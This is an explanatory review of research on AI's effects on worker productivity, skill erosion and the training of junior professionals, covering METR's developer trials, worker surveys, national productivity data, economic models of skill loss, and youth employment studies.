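The best-known evidence against AI's productivity benefits comes from a randomised trial of experienced software developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 developers working on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by splitting their work into more pieces.

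Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and even after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI is useless to programmers, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and newer models might do better on the same tasks.

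Newer models probably do save developers time. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the raw results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time taken with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
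| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, gives a combined speed-up of 6 percent, and between 5 and 25 percent depending on the tasks and developers. But METR considers its own figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. METR (2026) nonetheless concluded that recent models speed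 developers up meaningfully.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of a benefit, since they knew their own work. It may also be a sign of the effect Liu and colleagues proposed, in which quick help makes ordinary effort feel slow. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial did not test whether anyone had become worse at programming by hand.

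Estimates that rely on people's own judgement are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. This gap matters for the argument about time, because people may use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher can build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon, but it may add little to her project. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

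Some estimates for the AI companies themselves are higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes records from 22,000 developers in which individuals kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs and the number of incidents all grew several times faster. Some of the time one developer saves may therefore become extra work for a colleague.

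### Where the saved time goes

The argument that AI frees people for better work depends on what they do with the time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots can readily help with, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Of those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. About 30 percent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks. The savings were modest, averaging 3 percent, or about an hour a week, according to an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

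Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, and about 8 percent had where it did not. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, and 35 percent involved checking the AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Many teachers, for instance, now spend time detecting AI-written homework. The survey does not show whether people consider the new tasks better work than what they did before.

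Humlum and Vestergaard also linked their survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of chatbot users had changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who said they saved more than an hour a day. They may have overestimated the time they saved, as METR's developers did, their employers may have kept the benefit, or their work may have become easier without changing their pay or hours.

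However, users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. The link was strongest in IT support and absent in professions that require years of formal training, such as teaching. Perhaps AI helped people get jobs for which they lacked some of the skills, which would support the argument about weaker workers. But people who have just changed jobs may have more use for a chatbot.

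Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, conclude instead that workers mostly took the time AI saved them as leisure on the job. In mid-2025 they asked 5,512 workers in South Korea how much time AI saved on each task and how much more of that task they now completed. Recent users saved 3.8 percent of their working time on average, though about half saved almost nothing. People who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008).

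The data don't quite support that conclusion. Someone who uses AI to produce a fifth more in the same hours has saved no time by this measure, so the correlation would be near zero even if some people used the gain to save time and others used it to produce more. The Danish and Korean answers are also closer than they look, because people can fill a spare half-hour with another task that adds little to what their employer sells. If people did mostly rest, that benefits them and may well be worth having, but it doesn't support the argument about specialisation, which requires them to practise something else.

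### From single tasks to national output

If AI raised productivity as much across the economy as it does in experiments, the gains would appear in national figures. US output per hour outside farming rose 2.2 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). That was faster than in the 2010s, when growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year, but well below the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, when it averaged roughly twice that, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026).

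Economists disagree about how much of the improvement in productivity is due to AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view that businesses are starting to benefit from several years of costly adjustment. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent technology boom disappears once economists adjust the headline figure.

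Growth in total factor productivity has been less encouraging than growth in output per hour. Output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker or when staff work harder. Total factor productivity is the growth left over after counting the extra labour and equipment, and CSIS cites a version that also allows for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. That version grew by just 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers see the same pattern in the 1990s, when output per hour also sped up more than total factor productivity in the early part of the computer boom.

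The surveys suggest why large gains on single tasks are hard to find in national figures. In Korea, AI saved 1.4 percent of all working time, counting people who did not use it. By rough arithmetic, turning all of that time into output would have added a little under 0.6 percentage points to annual growth over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. US productivity is growing about 0.7 points a year faster than it did in the 2010s. If American workers saved similar amounts of time, AI could account for most of that improvement, or for hardly any of it if they used the time to rest. Models have become much stronger since those surveys, so the savings are probably larger now.

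The national figures also miss some gains. RAND points out that they largely overlook free digital services, including chatbots, and can understate improvements in quality. For example, if a Taobao customer gets the same refund through a faster and friendlier chat, the figures may barely change. They also would not show a decline in what workers can do without AI, as long as the AI keeps working.

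## When does handing over a skill cost more than it gains?

The gain from AI usually shows up immediately in output, while the loss of a skill may do no harm for years. The gain and the loss may also fall on different people. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) built a model that weighs the gain against the loss. They found that a person who foresees the whole loss of skill can still be right to accept it, and that the problem becomes more serious when someone else decides how much AI that person uses.

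### One worker and one tool

The model follows a single worker, who could be the retail analyst. She hands a share of her work to AI and does the rest herself. One equation gives her output and the other gives the change in her skill over time:

- Output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u
- Yearly change in skill = κ × (S̄ × (1 − u) − S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
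| u | Share of her work she does with AI | To be chosen |
| S | Her current skill, meaning what she produces alone | Starts at 1 |
| S̄ | Full skill, which she reaches if she always practises | 1 |
| α | What AI adds for any user, skilled or not | 1 |
| β | How much the value of AI work depends on the user's skill | 1 |
| γ | How fast the benefit shrinks as she hands over more | 1 |
| κ | How fast skill grows with practice and fades without it | 0.3 |
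| δ | How much less the decision-maker values later output | 0.1 |

The first half of the output equation is the work the worker does herself, and the second half is the work she does with AI. Each further piece of work she hands over gains her less than the last, presumably because she starts with the tasks that suit AI best. In the skill equation, someone who never uses AI moves towards full skill, while someone who hands over a quarter of her work moves towards three-quarters of full skill. With κ at 0.3, she covers half the remaining distance to that level in about 2.3 years. Caosun and Aral take a δ of 0.1 to represent a worker planning a ten-year career. At that value, output ten years away counts for 37 percent as much as output today.

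These values are illustrative, and a fully skilled analyst working alone produces an output of 1. Because β is 1, the analyst's skill adds as much to work done with AI as to work done without it, so the output equation simplifies to S + u − u².

Each additional unit of work she hands over adds 1 − 2u to her output now, where u is the share of her work she hands over. It also reduces her practice, which lowers her skill at a rate of 0.3 a year. Each unit of skill she loses reduces her future output by 2.5 units after discounting (1 divided by the sum of κ and δ), so the future loss is 0.75. She should keep handing over work until the gain falls to 0.75, which happens when u is 0.125, or 12.5 percent of her work.

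Her output then jumps from 1 to about 1.11. As her skill fades, her output drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.984, which is 1.6 percent lower than if she had never used the tool. She was still right to adopt it, because the gains come first and she gives later output less weight. Her total discounted output is 10.16 with AI and 10 without.

Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. In this example, it occurs only when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Catrinescu (2026) independently reproduced these thresholds in *The Capability Transfer*. A tool below this range isn't worth using, while one above it leaves her permanently better off. With α at 1.5, she does 37.5 percent of her work with AI, and her output jumps to 1.42 before settling at about 1.05.

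Her skill falls further with the stronger tool, to 0.625 instead of 0.875, but her output no longer falls because the tool now contributes more than she gives up. Once α reaches 2.75, her best choice is to hand over everything. Her skill then fades to nothing and her output settles at 1.75. That is an excellent result by the model's standard, but the AI in the model never breaks down or gets more expensive.

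### When someone else chooses

If the analyst chooses how much AI to use, she can't end up worse off by her own judgment, because she could have chosen none. The augmentation trap itself arises when the person who sets the amount of AI use does not bear the loss of skill. Caosun and Aral's main case is a manager who expects to move on after three years. Such a manager discounts future output at 0.33 a year, so output ten years away counts for less than 4 percent as much as output today.

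| Strength of tool (α) | Who chooses | AI use | Output at first | Output in the long run | Skill in the long run | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | Worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.984 | 0.875 | 10.16 |
| 1 | Manager | 26% | 1.19 | 0.931 | 0.74 | 9.97 |
| 1.5 | Worker | 37.5% | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.625 | 11.41 |
| 1.5 | Manager | 51% | 1.51 | 0.994 | 0.49 | 11.22 |

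With α at 1, the manager has the analyst use AI for 26 percent of her work, about twice what she would choose. This is worth 3.24 to the manager, against 3.03 without AI. It is worth 9.97 to the analyst, less than the 10 she would have had if the tool had never existed, so she is in the trap. With the stronger tool she is out of it, but the manager's choice still pushes long-run output slightly below 1. A stronger tool therefore prevents the long-run loss only if whoever sets its use is patient enough.

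In this example, the analyst loses at most about 2 percent of the value of her career to the trap, and that largest loss comes with a tool so weak that she would not use it at all. Her loss is larger if her skill is worth something to her outside this job. Caosun and Aral give the examples of side projects and of a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose coding ability lets her change jobs. If the analyst's skill is worth a sixth as much to her outside the job as it adds to her output in it, she can fall into the trap even with a perfectly patient employer, because the employer ignores that outside value. The model also counts all her output as her own gain, as if her pay rose with it. If her pay stays flat while her output rises, she is worse off than the table suggests.

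Differences between workers can also become permanent. When the benefit of AI depends little on skill (β below 1), the weakest workers gain most from it and use it most. They then lose skill, which gives them reason to use it more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end with no skill and those who start above it reach 5. An impatient manager raises this threshold, so a worker who would have narrowly reached full skill by her own choices may end with none. There were hints of a milder split in the patent trial.

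### When the AI can fail and the worker can leave

In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker stays with one employer and the AI never improves. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), the worker can leave, and the AI can improve but can also fail. The AI already does the task better than the worker, so involving her lowers output today. A firm may involve her anyway, because she has to do the work alone when the AI fails.

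The two-period model distinguishes progress in AI capability (how good the output is when the AI works) from progress in reliability (how often it works). The worker loses skill when she leaves the task to the AI. She gains skill by working alongside a good AI and by covering for it when it fails, so she gets no practice from an AI that never fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, she has to take part in a larger share of the work to maintain her skill. With the learning and erosion rates from one of the paper's illustrations, that share is 55 percent when the AI fails half the time and 86 percent when it fails a tenth of the time.

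If workers can't leave, the firm puts most of this effort into its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and a modestly competent stand-in is cheaper than an expert one. The firm puts in less effort when the AI is more reliable, since it will rarely need a stand-in, but how capable the AI is doesn't affect the firm's effort.

If workers can leave, the firm has a second reason to involve them in the work. Singh and colleagues assume that employers pay standard wages for standard jobs, so firms compete for staff by offering work that builds skill. Extra skill raises future pay most for workers who are already fairly good, and involving them reduces output least. In the final period, the firm therefore concentrates on workers just below the AI's level. When workers can leave, a more capable AI leads the firm to involve this group more, while a more reliable AI can lead it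 to involve them more or less.

Mobility is thus a possible check on short-sighted managers, since an employer that runs down its people's skills may lose them. This check can fail because workers take their skills with them when they leave. If workers pay little attention to how much a job teaches them, firms invest less in them than they would in people who could not leave. In one of the paper's examples, two identical firms make opposite choices. One involves its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other does not involve them at all, later benefits from the skill its rival built, and earns 7.73.

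Competition between employers also protects skills only if workers know which jobs build them and have a choice of jobs. People often misjudge what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's study did about their own speed, and some graduates have only one job offer.

### How much the assumptions matter

Caosun and Aral assume that every hour of work with AI is an hour of lost practice, which they acknowledge rules out uses of AI that build skill. Some trials contradict this assumption, including the one in which senior patent lawyers reviewed drafts better after three months with AI.

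The result depends heavily on this assumption, as a small change to the skill equation shows. Suppose a fifth of the analyst's time with AI counts as practice. With α at 1, she would then do 20 percent of her work with AI, and her long-run output would be exactly 1, which eliminates the loss. If half of that time counts as practice, her output settles at about 1.06. Nobody knows the true fraction for any office job, and it surely differs between an analyst who questions a draft and one who just forwards it.

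Other models reach similar conclusions about lost skill, but they provide less independent support than they appear to. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), for example, shows that more AI help can end up lowering output, but its model assumes that AI help replaces a worker's own effort one for one, which builds in a fall in skill. When the model's rate of skill loss goes to zero, the fall in output disappears.

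The second doubtful assumption is that the tool never changes. Caosun and Aral expect α to rise as AI improves, which favours adoption. If α for the analyst's tool rises from 1 to 1.25 within the first seven years, her output need never fall below its old level. AI has improved quickly enough that an employer should worry less about a loss due in seven years than the fixed-tool example suggests.

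However, Caosun and Aral point out that people tend to drift from active use to passive acceptance as a tool becomes familiar, so a use of AI that starts out beneficial can end up doing more harm than good even if the software doesn't change. In Catrinescu's version of the model, where AI takes over more kinds of work each year, a firm can also lose output later because it runs short of senior staff for the work AI can't do. In the main scenario, that loss begins after 2032 and reaches 9 percent of the firm's work by 2050. Catrinescu notes that these dates depend on rates nobody has measured.

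For the original model, Caosun and Aral give entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting as an example of the losing range and experienced doctors using diagnostic AI as an example of the winning one. They say that no practical test yet exists for telling which range a workplace is in. In the model, higher output in the first few years is compatible with either outcome.

### The typesetter objection

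If a machine does a job well, people may no longer need the skill. Catrinescu raises the objection that technology has always moved skills from people to equipment, and that nobody misses the in-house typesetter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that Plato condemned writing because people would rely on it instead of their memories, yet hardly anyone now thinks literacy made people less intelligent. People also use the time they save to learn new things. Caosun and Aral concede that a programmer who loses fluency in a language may become better at designing systems or judging AI output, and could be better off even where their model shows a loss.

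Catrinescu replies that AI, unlike earlier equipment, is made from the recorded work of people who practise a skill and goes out of date if they stop. By contrast, engineers who still drew by hand wrote the first computer drafting software, and a lathe works whether or not anyone can turn metal without it. The best evidence for this view is the decline of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answered one another's questions and which supplied much of the coding knowledge in early models. It received over 200,000 new questions a month at its 2014 peak and about 1,400 in July 2026.

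That shows that a source is shrinking, but not yet that AI is getting worse. The decline began before chatbots, and AI has become far better at programming during the steepest part of it. Catrinescu accepts that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check, as they often are with code, but expects the problem to remain in work where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Even there, AI companies can pay some experts to keep practising. This argument gives society a reason to keep some skilled people in every field, which *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models, but it gives an individual analyst little reason to keep writing her own reports.

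### Checking the AI's work

A worker has a better reason to write reports herself if she has to check the AI's drafts, since she may need that experience to see when a draft is wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because long careers taught them what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong.

The answer depends largely on whether people can learn to check work without being able to do it. For Catrinescu, the sharpest question the paper leaves open is whether someone who works through the AI and answers for its mistakes could learn where it goes wrong without ever doing the task unaided. The patent trial gives only a partial answer, because the seniors who improved at reviewing had already learned to draft. Employers can test the skill directly, and Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of the Tuck School of Business, who study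 how expertise fades when organisations use AI, advise them to find out whether their people can still spot errors. If staff with access to AI catch no more errors than the AI catches by itself, the employer is paying for reviews that add no protection against mistakes.

### Coping when the tool fails

The risk of the tool failing is easy to overstate. In the worked example, the analyst with the stronger tool would produce only 0.625 without it. But she would have to be without it about a ninth of the time before her average output fell below 1, not counting the practice she would get meanwhile. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), another model of skill loss, occasional failures even strengthen people's abilities because people practise during them. If a chatbot goes down, the analyst can also switch to another or, for a monthly report, wait an hour for it to come back.

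Averages matter less where a single failure is very harmful, as in a cockpit or an operating theatre. They also mislead when the AI gets an unusual case wrong, since a rival AI may make the same mistake. How well a person copes then seems to depend on earlier training. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) gives the example of abacus experts, who can calculate without the abacus because they keep a version of it in their heads.

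### Bargaining power

A skill can be worth keeping even if its owner rarely uses it, because it gives her the option to leave. Caosun and Aral expect workers who can credibly leave to get more say over how their employer uses AI. Customers of AI companies are in a similar position. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulates 10,000 people who work with or without AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Work without AI is worth up to 1, depending on skill, and work with AI is worth 0.6, so few people use AI. The value of work with AI then doubles to 1.2 for a while, as it might during a period of low prices, and falls back to 0.6.

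If the good period lasts 15 units of time, everyone's habits recover. If it lasts 17 (about four months if people reconsider their choice weekly), most people stay with AI in every run, although they would have been better off without it had they kept their skills. Anyone who tries to go back starts out unskilled, earns little, and usually gives up before recovering. Lambiotte finds that the speed of relearning determines whether people can go back at all, while the speed of forgetting affects how long the good period must last to trap them.

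Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and the people in it never look ahead, so the four-month figure is not a forecast. Real customers can switch to another AI company as long as several sell comparable tools. The bargaining argument is weakest when AI is much better than an expert at the same work. An employer then has little reason to fear losing someone whose best work the AI can match for a few dollars, and a customer who could go back to working by hand would not want to.

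Lambiotte's result suggests choosing which skills to hand over by how long they would take to relearn. The accountants in Northern Europe needed about two years to rebuild their skills. The analyst can safely forget how to format a chart, because she could relearn that in an afternoon. But learning to work out why a month is unusual took her years, and she would have no time to relearn it in the month when the AI got the explanation wrong.

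## Who trains the next generation of experts if AI does the junior work?

If a company's analysts can no longer explain an odd month of sales, it can hire someone who can, as long as other companies still train such people. Most experienced analysts learned by doing the simple parts of the job for years, next to someone who could do the hard parts. AI is now good at many of the simple parts. If employers stop paying beginners to do them, a profession could run short of experts even though nobody in it has lost a skill.

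### How junior work pays for training

Long before generative AI, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm gains little by paying for general skills, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Beginners cannot easily pay for the training themselves. According to Kellogg Insight (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo assume that an apprentice has too little money to pay a master and cannot simply promise to pay later.

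Junior work can pay for a new employee's training. Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. The firm recovers the cost of training her before she can leave, and she learns by reading many contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses much of that income, but she still needs the practice. The firm would then have to pay for her training out of its profits, which Becker expected firms to avoid because trained workers can leave.

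*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture that each herder overgrazes because most of the harm falls on the others. An employer that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings but shares the loss of a trained worker with every other employer that might later have hired them. That employer can still recruit experienced people whom others trained. The damage is hard to see because existing experts go on working well for years.

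Lovett predicts a shortage of experts but does not claim that one has arrived. The prediction applies where AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn, schools can't teach the skill instead, and employers draw on a common pool of staff. It fits nursing and the building trades poorly. Employers might also avoid a shortage by agreeing on rules, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities have often done to protect shared resources. A shortage would raise experts' pay, which would give young people more reason to accept a poorly paid job that teaches them a lot. But people who start training when the shortage appears will not be experts for years. Lovett accepts that the shortage will matter much less if AI no longer needs experts to check it by then.

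Employers may also find it harder to tell which beginners to promote. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that many professions judge people by their early work, such as a researcher's publications or a lawyer's briefs. AI makes this work a poorer guide to skill. In the patent trial, for instance, a partner who saw only the juniors' AI-assisted drafts could easily have promoted the wrong person.

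### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which followed millions of workers up to September 2025 using records from ADP, a payroll company for American firms. The study divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth, which includes software development and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The 16 percent estimate allows for changes that affected a whole firm, so it should not simply reflect trouble at firms that employ many young programmers.

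Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with data to June 2026 and a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. The earlier 16 percent estimate comes from a different method and is not comparable. Estimates by that older method also became less stable after the researchers improved how they match jobs to occupations.

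The gap arises mainly because firms hire fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young people in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, and base pay has changed little. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage records, people mostly get Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6 percent.

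### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted the gap for several of the many other changes in the American labour market after 2020, using firms with records back to 2018. The table compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths, with plausible ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Employment growth in most exposed jobs, relative to least exposed | Plausible range |
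|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower | 11 to 25 lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower | 10 to 26 lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower | 6 to 24 lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower | 20 lower to 1 higher |
| All three | 8 points lower | 19 lower to 3 higher |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference here, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI. But that sensitivity was estimated from earlier rate changes, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so the adjustment may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Still, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

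Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but leaving out those firms, or all computer occupations, barely changes the result. A more serious problem is that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. By rough arithmetic, it fell about 5 points a year both before and after the release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if a pandemic boom were simply unwinding, the decline should have stopped once employment was back to normal, and it didn't. This is a good reason to look for a lasting cause, though they accept that remote work and disrupted schooling could also be involved.

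Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, which may mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at what people learn from books, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

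The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau. It was about 2 points there between 2022 and 2024 and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records for the same years. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ most in education, health care and public administration, and a revision to the survey's population weights may explain some of that difference.

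Other research, including the Danish study of chatbot users, has found little or no effect, though that study's average across all ages could hide a fall in hiring of young people. Catrinescu reports that the OECD says the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and that the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to the business cycle. In spring 2026, American employers also planned to increase graduate hiring by a median of 5.6 percent.

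AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring, because the gap is concentrated among the young and in jobs where people use AI to replace their own work. The national effect is probably well below 19 percent. Even a 19 percent fall would not necessarily reduce the number of future experts by 19 percent, since many juniors never become experts and firms could promote a larger share of those they hire.

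### What the theories predict

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo ask when apprenticeships remain profitable. Seniors earn money from training juniors because juniors do useful work while they learn. AI lowers the value of that work, but it may also make fully trained workers more productive, which makes training more worthwhile. The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If this ratio exceeds about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI.

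Suppose a novice who barely beats the AI produces 100 units of work a day and an expert produces 300. The ratio of expert to novice output is 3, and training continues. If a better AI raises only the novice's output, to 150, the ratio falls to 2. The expert has less to teach that AI can't already do, so training gets shorter and may stop altogether. But if the better AI also raises the expert's output to 450, the ratio is 3 again. The theory therefore predicts that training will survive in professions where experts remain far ahead of AI and disappear where AI has nearly caught up.

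Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, predicts that training can get worse even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In this model, novices pick up the skill of the expert they work beside. If AI reduces the number of juniors that the best lawyer in a city needs from four to two, the other two find work with a mediocre lawyer who could not previously attract any. More legal work gets done and all four juniors still have jobs, but only two learn from the best lawyer. Fewer people can then teach the best methods to the next generation, so those methods spread more slowly and growth can slow.

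The juniors would gladly work for the best lawyer for nothing, or even pay to do so. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow against their skills because a bank can't seize skills as collateral. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The effect reverses if AI also frees the best lawyer to run three cases at once with two juniors on each, because six people then learn from her. Ide thinks the first outcome fits the early evidence better, but the evidence on where juniors go instead is still anecdotal. Researchers would need to follow young workers to see whom they end up working for, since payroll totals don't show this.

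*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, is more about society's shared knowledge than about jobs. In its model, good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk he or she can bear (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). People usually learn both at once, and in doing so they add a little to the general knowledge that everyone uses. They get no reward for that contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to put into learning.

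An AI that gives good personal advice makes the effort of learning less worthwhile. Each person is better off today but contributes less to general knowledge, so it shrinks. That makes learning less rewarding for the next generation, who try even less. If people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, which the three economists call "knowledge collapse". More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. They suggest deliberately making its advice less accurate. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

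Critics question several of the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal that shares Lovett's title, objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that no government is likely to make AI worse on purpose. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people cannot pass on what they know to the young. The original paper does include a version in which AI generates some knowledge without people. In that version, general knowledge shrinks but does not vanish, as long as AI remains an imperfect substitute for human learning. This kind of collapse becomes less of a concern as AI becomes able to do more original research.

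Other economists are more worried about the supply of people who can check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people learn to check work by first doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of future checkers just as AI gives them more to check. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop." They also expect simulated practice with AI to shorten training, which could make up some of the loss. Catrinescu's model predicts that junior jobs will recover after about 2027 as AI lets juniors do more of what seniors used to do, though juniors would then get less of the practice that makes them seniors.

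### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Whether AI makes a job harder to enter may depend on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that each worker must be able to do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, only the demanding ones are left, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and the number of workers falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so the number of workers rises and pay falls.

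Computers took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping, which left the clerks with problems that needed judgement, such as working out why two sets of figures disagreed. Inventory clerks also lost routine tasks to computers, but those tasks were the most skilled part of their job, so they were left with mostly counting and stocking.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
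|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared descriptions of each job from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. This measure is crude, but it predicts which jobs pay well. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

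AI could make the retail analyst's job harder or easier to get. If AI only pulls the figures and formats the tables, the analyst still has to explain them, and beginners who can't do that won't be hired. The job would then pay more. If AI provides the explanations too, and someone only has to send them to the right manager, far more people could do the job, and it would pay less. The fall in young people's employment fits the first case better. But the theory also predicts higher pay in that case, and payroll records show little change in pay. Employers may be slow to adjust wages, or AI may be replacing some easy and some expert tasks in the same jobs.

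### What employers ask for and what they pay for

Job postings give an early sign of which skills firms think they need less. In *Skill Deprioritization*, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) studied postings from 1,820 listed American companies around the release of ChatGPT and compared firms with more and less exposure to AI. The more exposed firms reduced their demand for skills in dividing projects into tasks by 23 percent and for coordination skills by 21.3 percent. Their demand for monitoring skills also fell, but demand for skills in resolving conflicts and assigning tasks did not change significantly. The declines grew after the release of GPT-4.

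The declines came very soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Devigili and colleagues interpret them as reflecting what firms expected AI to do. Technology companies were also cutting back at about that time, which may explain some of the decline. Even if AI caused it, the postings show only that employers asked for less of a skill, not that anyone became worse at it.

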